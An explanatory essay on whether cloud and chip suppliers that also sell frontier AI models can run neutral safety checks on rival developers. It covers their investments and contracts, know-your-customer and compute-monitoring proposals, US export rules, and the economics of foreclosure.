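# Can Compute Providers That Compete With Their Customers Serve as Neutral Safety Checkpoints?

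## Which compute suppliers compete with the AI developers they serve

Compute providers sell or rent the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. Several of the largest also build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and sell them to the same businesses their compute customers want to reach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which sell their own models.

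Economists call a company vertically integrated when it operates at more than one stage of a supply chain, as an oil company does when it owns both refineries and filling stations. Vertical integration is common and often harmless, but it becomes awkward when the company also supplies independent firms that compete with it further down the chain. An independent filling station, for example, may have to buy its petrol from the owner of the station across the road. An integrated supplier of compute is a compute provider that also develops frontier models, alone or through an affiliate, and so competes with some of its customers.

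Competition authorities have examined compute suppliers that compete with their customers because of their usual concerns about price and access, and safety policy adds another reason to do so. Training a frontier model takes so much hardware that its owner is well placed to notice the training, and various proposals would have compute providers verify their customers' identities, monitor how they use computing power, or test their models. Any of these would create a safety checkpoint, a point at which someone can verify, monitor, test, report or stop an AI developer's activity for safety reasons.

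A checkpoint is neutral if its operator applies the same rule to rivals, partners and its own models, reaches the same result when the evidence is the same, and does not use what the check reveals for any other purpose. A cloud company that put every model, including its own, through an identical test but then gave the results to its product team would not be neutral, even though it tested every model equally.

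### From chips to applications

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal competition authority, divides the industry into four layers. The bottom layer is AI chips, which perform many calculations in parallel. Developers need them for training, which produces the model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs) for this work and pay firms such as TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also designed AI chips, but as of January 2025 customers could not buy them and could only rent time on them through the designer's own cloud.

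The second layer is the cloud, the data centres that hold the chips, with the networking, cooling and electricity to run thousands of them as one machine. Models form the third layer, and applications such as chatbots and coding tools form the fourth. Google works at every level, since it designs chips, rents them out, trains the Gemini models and puts Gemini's answers into its search engine. The large clouds also run marketplaces where businesses can choose among models from several developers, so the company that rents computing power to a developer often sells that developer's models too. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the company earned 11% of its revenue through such marketplaces in 2023 and around 44% between January and September 2026.

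Developers rent computing power mainly because of cost and time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the figure would move towards $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A data centre also needs land, permits and a power supply before anyone can train a model in it. One of the cloud companies told the FTC that the quality of results now depended mostly on how much computing power a developer could use for training. Waiting for a new data centre would therefore put a developer at a disadvantage.

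The sums have since exceeded those forecasts. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The next quarter, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's total compute commitments at $895.4 billion as of November.

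Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it will lease data centres that outside partners build and manage for it, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years before interest. But Forlini lists Google and Amazon among the largest potential financiers of Anthropic's infrastructure, at $20 billion and $15 billion, behind the chip company Broadcom at $42 billion.

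### Who supplied whom in late 2026

The table covers the main relationships. Oracle and CoreWeave are there for contrast, because they rent out AI capacity without selling a frontier model.

| Supplier | Own models | Main rival customers | Equity stakes in customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | 14.6% of Anthropic; agreed investment in OpenAI |
| Microsoft | In-house models, Copilot assistant | OpenAI, Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); shares in Anthropic |
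| Google | Gemini | Anthropic | 13.4% of Anthropic |
| SpaceX | Grok | Anthropic, Reflection AI | None known |
| Nvidia | Nemotron (open-weight) | Buyers of its chips, including SpaceX | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Reflection AI, CoreWeave |
| Oracle | No frontier model | None | None known in a frontier developer |
| CoreWeave | No frontier model | None | None known in a frontier developer |

The figures for Amazon and Google date from Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. At the listing price, Lichtenberg valued Amazon's holding at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. Amazon also has notes it could convert into more shares, which would raise its holding to 23.6%, but a contractual cap that Amazon chose not to waive prevents that for now.

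Microsoft has ties to both leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, according to the Chinese financial news report *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (金融界, 2026), though later share issues may have diluted that stake. *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that in November 2025 Microsoft also promised up to $5 billion to Anthropic, in a deal that included a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI no longer relies on Microsoft alone. It has signed a cloud deal with Amazon, which agreed to invest billions in it, as Shishene Jing, a former FTC staff member who worked on the partnership study, noted in ProMarket.

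SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in 2026. Between May and October, it agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a second tenant, the open-source developer Reflection AI, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for capacity in a data centre. Nvidia makes the chips in that data centre and owns part of Reflection.

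It is debatable whether Nvidia counts as an integrated supplier. It publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it matters here because of its chips and shareholdings. Nvidia and six other chip and cloud companies agreed to buy a combined $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the listing. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy $10 billion of that stock.

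Synergy Research Group estimates that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). It puts Amazon's share of the market at 26%, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier, though Google had gained three points and Amazon had lost three. Oracle had 4%, SpaceX 3% and CoreWeave 2%.

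These numbers cover all kinds of cloud spending, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the chips that matter for frontier training. They do suggest that a large developer would find it hard to avoid integrated suppliers altogether. Oracle and CoreWeave together have about a tenth of the big three's share. The ranking also includes Anthropic at 2% and OpenAI at around 1%, so AI developers now appear alongside the companies that supply their compute.

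### The contracts behind the partnerships

The FTC's account of the terms is still the fullest public one, although it describes an earlier stage. In January 2024 the agency ordered companies, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The companies supplied material up to September 2024. FTC staff published the results in January 2025, with heavy redactions and often without naming the partnership, and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships in 2024 and closed them.

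All three partnerships gave the cloud company an ownership interest or a right to profits. According to public reports, Microsoft had by then invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares. Press reports said that in each partnership the cloud company received a share of the revenue from its partner's models, in some cases including sales the developer made directly. Internal documents confirmed revenue-sharing in more than one partnership. Some of the companies had also considered that the cloud partner might eventually acquire the developer.

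The invested money largely came back to the cloud companies, because the developers promised in return to spend billions on their investors' clouds, at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. FTC staff called this circular spending. It appealed to one company because, by its internal reasoning, it could resell the capacity or use it in-house if the developer failed to pay, so it risked much less than the headline investment implied. One of the investors had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

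Rights of control varied more. At least one cloud partner received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. The strictest term in the study, which applied in at least one partnership, was a parity clause. Under it, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers.

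Some of the developers' discounts were significantly larger than certain discounts the clouds advertised to the public. Google was at the time advertising around 56% off some GPU services for a three-year commitment. The larger discounts don't necessarily show favouritism, because large customers of every kind negotiate in private. The FTC had not asked what other large customers paid, so its staff could not tell whether the partners got a better deal than an unaffiliated developer of the same size. Exclusive hardware is clearer evidence of favouritism. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use, one of the five largest publicly disclosed in the world.

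Two years later, the deals have a similar structure but involve far more money. Anthropic now owes Google at least $121.3 billion through July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a further $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft. The minimum owed to Google is about forty times what the FTC recorded. Investment has also become more conditional. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

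### Competing, investing and doing both

Other things being equal, a supplier that competes with a customer gains when that customer has a setback, because some of the customer's buyers will switch to the supplier. SpaceX is the closest example. It has no known stake in Anthropic, sells Grok in competition with Claude, and has bought Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

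A supplier that invests in a customer gains when that customer does well. This may hurt its other customers, since the supplier has a reason to give priority to the companies it has invested in. Jing makes this argument about Nvidia, whose best chips are scarce, but notes that there is no public evidence of Nvidia doing this.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft both invest in AI developers and compete with them, which makes their interests harder to judge. If Anthropic's value falls by $100, Google loses $13.40 as a shareholder, but it may recover some or all of that if Claude's customers move to Gemini. How many would choose Gemini over ChatGPT is an empirical question. Google has two reasons to be unhelpful to a developer in which it owns no stake, because that developer competes with both Google's own models and Anthropic. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft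 are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

In these cases, ownership brings profit but little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, and a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Amazon and Google cannot outvote anyone at Anthropic, so their leverage comes from the supply contracts and the marketplaces where customers buy Claude.

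Rent also ties a supplier to a developer financially, even if the supplier owns no shares in it. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. A supplier with that much at stake would lose substantial revenue if it drove the customer away, whatever it thinks of the customer's models. Oracle and CoreWeave, which have no frontier models and do not compete with developers, would also lose rent if they turned a large one away.

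## The checks a compute supplier could run

A supplier's stake in a customer matters for safety only when the supplier must make a decision about that customer. Checking a company's name against a sanctions list leaves almost no room for favour or malice, but a supplier has a great deal of room for both when it decides whether a training run looks suspicious and should be paused while staff investigate. Proposals for compute oversight include both kinds of task, often under the same heading.

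*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity, ownership and intended use before or during service. Banks already run such checks to catch money launderers. At the time, export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them, and the checks would show the government who the renters were. They would also show which companies were training the most powerful models in the United States. Microsoft, one of the suppliers that would have to run the checks, had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim wrote that if the government later regulated models above a certain size, the compute provider could act as a "natural checkpoint".

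Governments often have to rely on developers' own reports, and developers have growing incentives to obscure their results, so a compute provider could supply independent evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the provider a larger job with four roles. As a securer, it protects models from theft with guarded buildings, firewalls and barriers between customers' machines. As a record keeper, it retains data on who used which machines and for how long. As a verifier, it compares that data with what the customer has declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off access when a customer breaks the rules.

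Securing a model mostly serves the customer's interests, and providers already do it for commercial reasons. Record keeping is also routine, because providers need the data to bill customers. Problems start with verification, where the provider must judge a customer, and grow when the provider acts on that judgment.

### Finding out who the customer is

Egan and Heim list what a supplier might collect, starting with the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, directors and board members. The supplier would also identify the beneficial owners (people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it) and record their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The customer would explain in general terms what it would use the computing power for. If it planned to sublet any, the supplier would look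 into the subtenants too.

Most cloud customers would never face the full check, because it would apply only above a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting this at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. Customers can approach the threshold gradually, so the supplier would set up internal alerts at, say, 50% and 80% of it. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since frontier developers use far more computing power than anyone else and usually negotiate such orders with a sales team.

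The supplier can settle much of this by checking company registers and official lists, such as the US Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. But the government would also define "high-risk" profiles and require suppliers to report customers who matched them. Some of the suggested criteria are vague about what counts as a "significant" tie to a country of concern, or how clear the source of a company's funding must be.

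Egan and Heim suggested treating a request for significantly more computing power than current cutting-edge models typically need as a possible sign of high risk. This could give early warning of a sudden advance, but a frontier developer that wants to build a bigger model than its competitors would normally make the same request. A supplier that also develops its own models would receive such requests from its rivals, but would not have to report its own plans unless the rule covered in-house computing power.

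The supplier also has some choice over how thoroughly to investigate a customer. When banks check higher-risk customers, they can commission an intelligence report on the company or its owners. Heim and colleagues thought compute suppliers might need such methods against a well-resourced organisation that was hiding its identity. A supplier could accept one customer's paperwork at face value and spend weeks investigating another, and it might be able to justify both decisions.

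Suppliers will find it hard to avoid using some discretion, because customers may try to evade the checks. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly divide its work among several accounts or suppliers. To catch this, suppliers may need to compare customer lists, which antitrust law may restrict because they are competitors. Egan and Heim asked the competition authorities for guidance and pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

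### Estimating what the customer is doing

Usage monitoring means observing how a customer uses computing power, from billing totals to signs that a large training run is under way. In its simplest form it is a multiplication. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it took, and a supplier can estimate this from four figures:

**Operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

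Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If utilisation is 40%, the estimate is:

30,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

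This is just over 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs. The bill lists the number of chips, their type and the rental period, and the customer can hardly falsify these. But utilisation is an estimate, and in this example it determines whether the total crosses the threshold. At 30% the total is 7.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, and at 50% it is 1.3 × 10²⁶. A supplier that could choose the utilisation rate could put a rival above the threshold and its own model below it, even if both used identical hardware. A regulator could prevent this by fixing one rate for everyone.

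The calculation also assumes that the customer used all the rented compute to train one model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim noted that total use may be two to four times what that run needs. The estimate is therefore an upper limit for any single model trained on those machines. If a developer uses several suppliers, one supplier's estimate can also be far below the developer's total use. Anthropic rents from four integrated suppliers, so none of them could work out Anthropic's total from its own invoices. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wanted suppliers to standardise and combine their reports.

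A supplier can tell training from other work by looking at how its machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. A model answering customers' requests, by contrast, needs a steady internet connection. Suppliers can see power consumption and network traffic without opening any files. In six interviews, compute providers said they often already collected this kind of information to improve their service.

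Software can classify these patterns, though it is hard to say how well it would do in practice. Heim and colleagues cite research by Weiss and others in which a classifier reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs, using data from over 3,000 jobs on a research system. Researchers in this field have mostly generated such data by running the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and a commercial cloud is more varied. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, comparing the declaration with the classifier's result, and having staff follow up when the result is uncertain.

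A customer can try to disguise its training run, though this would probably slow the training. Without seeing the customer's code or data, the supplier also can't tell much of what a safety regulator might want to know, such as what material went into the model or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test. Capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including dangerous things, therefore needs a different kind of access. Confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip processes data that the supplier cannot read, might one day let a customer prove such facts without handing over the underlying information, but Heim and colleagues said that this would take more research.

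### Reporting a customer or cutting it off

Suppliers can already stop a customer because they control the machines and the accounts. Heim and colleagues considered closing an account highly feasible, but they did not think a supplier could yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Short of closing an account, a supplier could ask for an explanation, slow the service, reduce the number of chips, stop a job or impose a fine. It could also refer the matter to a regulator without changing the customer's service.

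A decision to deny a customer compute may be based on identity checks, usage data or police intelligence. The supplier's discretion depends mainly on who makes the decision. If a regulator orders the supplier to stop serving a company, it only has to comply. A law could also bar the supplier from providing a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The supplier would then only have to check for the right document.

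Heim and colleagues also described less automatic uses. A supplier might limit a customer's computing power when it saw "red flags", pending further investigation. It might also write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them itself, which they presented as a way to promote responsible practice beyond legal requirements. This is the most sensitive power in either paper for an integrated supplier, because the company would write the rule, decide whether a competitor had broken it and choose the penalty.

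They recommended separating verification from enforcement, partly because a violation need not always lead to a loss of access. This would also help with neutrality, because a supplier that only sends facts to an official cannot delay a rival's training run on its own authority. The supplier can still choose which facts to send, however, and a failure to report is especially hard to detect because the regulator may never learn that there was anything to report.

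Egan and Heim recognised part of this problem. They asked how a regulator would discover that a supplier was neglecting its duties when the supplier knew much more about the technology. They suggested spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers and substantial fines. Their concern had a precedent in banking, where regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the US Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

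### Confidentiality and the supplier's own models

Both papers try to protect customers by keeping suppliers away from their code and data. Egan and Heim relied on chip-hours and the way a customer's chips are networked, both of which the supplier knows from the order. They warned that anything more intrusive could provoke an industry backlash. Heim and colleagues were willing to use more detailed measurements of how the chips behave, but acknowledged that some of these might expose details of a customer's data.

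These limits would reassure a customer worried about the theft of its model. They would be less reassuring to a customer whose supplier sells a competing model, because the size and timing of a training run are also commercially useful to a competitor.

The papers also consider companies that train models on their own machines. Egan and Heim said it "could be desirable" for such companies to monitor themselves and keep the same records, but thought the government would probably need new legal authority to require it. Heim and colleagues wrote more firmly that a company should not be able to avoid the rules by describing its use as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. Google's Gemini team and Anthropic would then have the same obligations on Google's cloud, but Google would still be inspecting both itself and a rival.

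Heim and colleagues expected the measures to have a limited effect on competition and left a detailed discussion to others. They expected this because the measures would apply only to suppliers able to support the largest AI systems and to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This is a good answer to the worry that compliance costs will crush small companies. But the few customers still covered are mostly frontier developers, which compete with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and so are the most exposed to a biased supplier.

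### The rules so far

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department made the first serious attempt to put KYC into law. It proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Part of its authority came from an order President Trump signed in 2021 to combat hacking, and the requirement to report AI training came from Biden's Executive Order 14110. Because the proposed rule covered only foreign customers, it would have had little effect on the relationship between a US cloud company and a US rival such as OpenAI. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to add domestic customers.

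Commerce had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. The department therefore kept its authority over identity checks, though the proposal's future has been unclear since.

California's legislature went further in one respect by passing a bill, SB 1047, that also covered domestic customers. It applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from, keep records of its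 compliance for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not specify when the operator should shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A narrower federal rule, now in force, grew out of a gap between buying chips and renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to those controls, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, a restriction it restated in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License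 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But a Chinese company could still rent from a data centre that someone else owned. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

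The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres already providing that much computing power to these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

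"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used for chips since its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication roughly offsets this. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

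| Nvidia chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. A cluster of 758 H100s is about a fortieth the size of the one in the worked example and would need nearly eleven years to complete the same run. The rule also measures capacity, whereas a training threshold measures accumulated use, so a supplier can apply it by counting the chips it has set aside for a customer before the customer has run anything on them.

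The count is simple, but deciding what to include in it is harder. The threshold applies across "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so a supplier with several sites must decide whether its network fits that description. It must also trace a customer's ultimate parent. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage of the rule that requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and the government can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. A cautious supplier therefore has reason to turn away a customer whose ownership is merely doubtful.

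Nvidia went beyond any such calculation. Shortly before BIS issued the rule, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had required cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. The government's test concerns the computing power that Chinese companies receive, while Nvidia's concerned a customer's whole business, so a cloud company could pass one and fail the other. Nvidia may have had good reasons for its stricter policy, but it chose the threshold itself, and its customers had to deal with the consequences.

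The November rule gives an integrated supplier little opportunity to obstruct an American developer, because whether it applies depends on foreign headquarters and ownership. But it may make it easier for large American cloud providers to expand in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand than for local competitors. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to those countries, though Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with US headquarters or a US parent.

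### From counting to judging

KYC, monitoring and enforcement each include both mechanical steps and steps that require judgement, so the table ranks the individual steps rather than the three tasks, starting with the most mechanical. Carrying out an official order ranks high because someone else has made the decision, even though the effect on the customer is severe. Reporting a customer may do no harm at first, but it ranks lower because the supplier decides what looks suspicious.

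| Step | What determines the result | What the supplier can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and chip-hours | Billing records and a formula | The utilisation rate, unless a regulator fixes it |
| Checking names against official lists | Registers and government lists | How far to pursue aliases and shell companies |
| Carrying out an official order to stop service | The regulator's decision | The speed of compliance |
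| Classifying work as training | Usage patterns and the customer's declaration | How certain to be, and when to investigate |
| Reporting a customer as high-risk | Partly vague criteria, such as "significant" foreign ties | Whether the facts fit, and which facts to include |
| Restricting service on the supplier's own initiative | The supplier's terms and its own suspicions | The rule, the finding, the penalty and its duration |

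## When a supplier gains by harming a rival customer

A compute supplier that can restrict a rival's service on its own initiative may not want to, because it would lose the rival's payments. Economists use the term foreclosure for denying a rival an input it needs, or supplying it on worse terms, to weaken it in another market. They disagree about when a company would accept the lost revenue to do this. A supplier has a motive to find fault with a rival in a safety check if it would profit from foreclosure, but little reason to if it would lose money.

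### One monopoly profit

Courts long suspected that a company with a monopoly on an essential input would try to take over the businesses that used it. In the 1970s Robert Bork and Richard Posner, leading figures in the Chicago School of antitrust, argued that the monopolist usually had nothing to gain by doing so. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) explains their reasoning. Only the final customers bring money into the supply chain, so there is only one profit to take, and the monopolist can already take it through the price of the input.

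Suppose one company supplies all the computing power developers can use. Each unit of AI service takes one unit of compute, which costs the supplier $30 to provide, and developers have no other costs. Nobody will pay $150 for the service, and each dollar off that price sells one more unit. The highest possible profit in this market is $3,600, from selling 60 units at $90 and making $60 on each.

If many developers compete so hard that they resell compute at cost, the supplier can charge them $90 a unit and take the whole $3,600. If it instead bought one developer and refused to supply the others, it would still earn $3,600. Exclusion might even cost it money if a rival could produce the service for $5 a unit less than the supplier's own model division, because the rival could then pay up to $5 a unit more for compute.

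This conclusion holds only if the supplier has a secure monopoly and developers must use compute in a fixed proportion to what they sell, assumptions that Riordan (2005) examines in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*. In practice, a developer facing a high compute price can train a smaller model or spend more on engineers, so the supplier cannot collect the whole profit just by raising its price.

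The supplier must also be able to set a price and refuse to bargain, which seems unlikely when the customer is as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. Riordan adds that owning a competing product strengthens a supplier's position in such negotiations. If talks with one developer stall, some of its customers move to competitors, and a supplier that owns one of those competitors gains part of that business. The supplier can therefore hold out longer and may win better terms without cutting anyone off.

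Evidence from American railways also fits the Chicago argument poorly. Riordan discusses a 1992 study by Grimm, Winston and Evans of routes on which one railway controlled part of the journey and faced competitors on the rest. Shippers did significantly better where there was more competition on the rest of the route. That competition should have made no difference to them if the railway could take the whole profit through its monopoly stretch. Price regulation may be the reason, since a railway that cannot charge the full monopoly price on its own stretch cannot take the whole profit there.

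### A promise the supplier cannot keep

Even an unregulated monopolist may be unable to get the monopoly price. Rey and Tirole compare such a monopolist to a patent owner, who would earn most by selling only a few licences. After selling those, the owner can make a little more by selling another, which hurts the earlier buyers. Buyers expect this and pay less from the start.

The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose there are now only two developers, A and B, and the supplier tries to sell each of them 30 units at $90 per unit. Once B has agreed, the supplier and A can do better by secretly settling on 45 units for A instead of 30. The price of the service falls to $75, but the profit on A's business rises from $1,800 to $2,025, which the supplier and A can divide between them. B paid $2,700 for its compute and takes in only $2,250.

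B expects this, so it refuses to pay $90. The supplier has a reason to break its word unless it sells 40 units to each developer. The price of the service is then $70, and the supplier earns $3,200. It could recover the other $400 by merging with A. The merged company would sell 60 units through A and none to B, because anything it sold to B would lower the price of its own service. Customers would pay $90 instead of $70.

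The supplier's problem grows with the number of developers. Its profit falls to $2,000 with five developers and $1,100 with eleven. Rey and Tirole expect a similar effect when the developers' products are close substitutes, so a supplier has the most to gain from exclusion where competition is toughest.

The original model, from Hart and Tirole's *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990), requires secret contracts. If B could see A's deal before signing, the supplier could not surprise it. The model also requires B to believe, when it receives an unexpected offer, that A is still getting the usual one. If B instead believed that A always received the same offer as B, the supplier could collect its $3,600 without a merger. Cloud companies and developers do negotiate large contracts in private, although Anthropic had to disclose its main commitments when it listed its shares.

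Martin, Norman and Snyder tested the theory in 2001 by having people play the supplier and the two developers. Rey and Tirole report that output stayed close to the monopoly level when the supplier made its offers publicly or had merged with a developer. When an independent supplier made secret offers, it often sold more and earned less, as the theory predicts. But the players' beliefs about each other's offers varied widely, and the independent supplier had to share the profit more evenly than the model implies.

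In this model, a rule that every developer must get the same terms could backfire. It would give the supplier the credible promise it lacked, because the supplier could no longer offer A a better deal in secret. The supplier could then go back to earning $3,600, and customers would pay $90 again. Rey and Tirole left out the possible benefits of such rules, and their result concerns prices rather than safety checks.

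The supplier could sign an exclusive contract with A instead of buying it, but Hart and Tirole argue that A would find it hard to check what the supplier shipped to others, and that courts have often been hostile to exclusive contracts. A more serious problem in applying the model to AI is that no compute provider has a monopoly. Hart and Tirole find that if B can turn to a second, more expensive supplier, the merged company will keep selling to B. It will offer the quantity that the second supplier would have offered, at a slightly lower price. If the two suppliers are equally efficient, there is no monopoly profit to recover, so this motive for exclusion disappears.

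A shortage of computing power can both weaken and strengthen a supplier's motive to merge with a developer. If everyone knows that the supplier has only 60 units, B has less reason to fear a secret sale to A, so the supplier has less need of a merger to make its promise credible. But Hart and Tirole also modelled suppliers that could not meet all their customers' needs, and found another reason to merge. A supplier that owns a developer serves that developer first, and the independent developer may lose so much that it leaves the market. Large suppliers gain more from such a merger than small ones. This version of the model describes compute providers better, because they are not monopolists and sometimes run short of chips.

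### Making a rival less efficient

Models in which a supplier refuses outright to serve a competitor leave out many other ways to hurt it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) pointed out that a company can profit from its competitors' higher costs even if all of them stay in business. In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss to drive its rivals out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs may not require an initial loss, because a rival with higher costs soon cuts its output, which immediately lets the other company raise its price or sell more.

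Their model has one dominant company and a group of small competitors that take the market price as given. The strategy is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's average cost, holding that company's output constant. Suppose a new requirement adds $6 to the small competitors' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant company's. If the market price rises by $3 as a result, the dominant company makes an extra $2 on every unit. Salop and Scheffman gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. A safety requirement modelled on one supplier's existing practices could work the same way.

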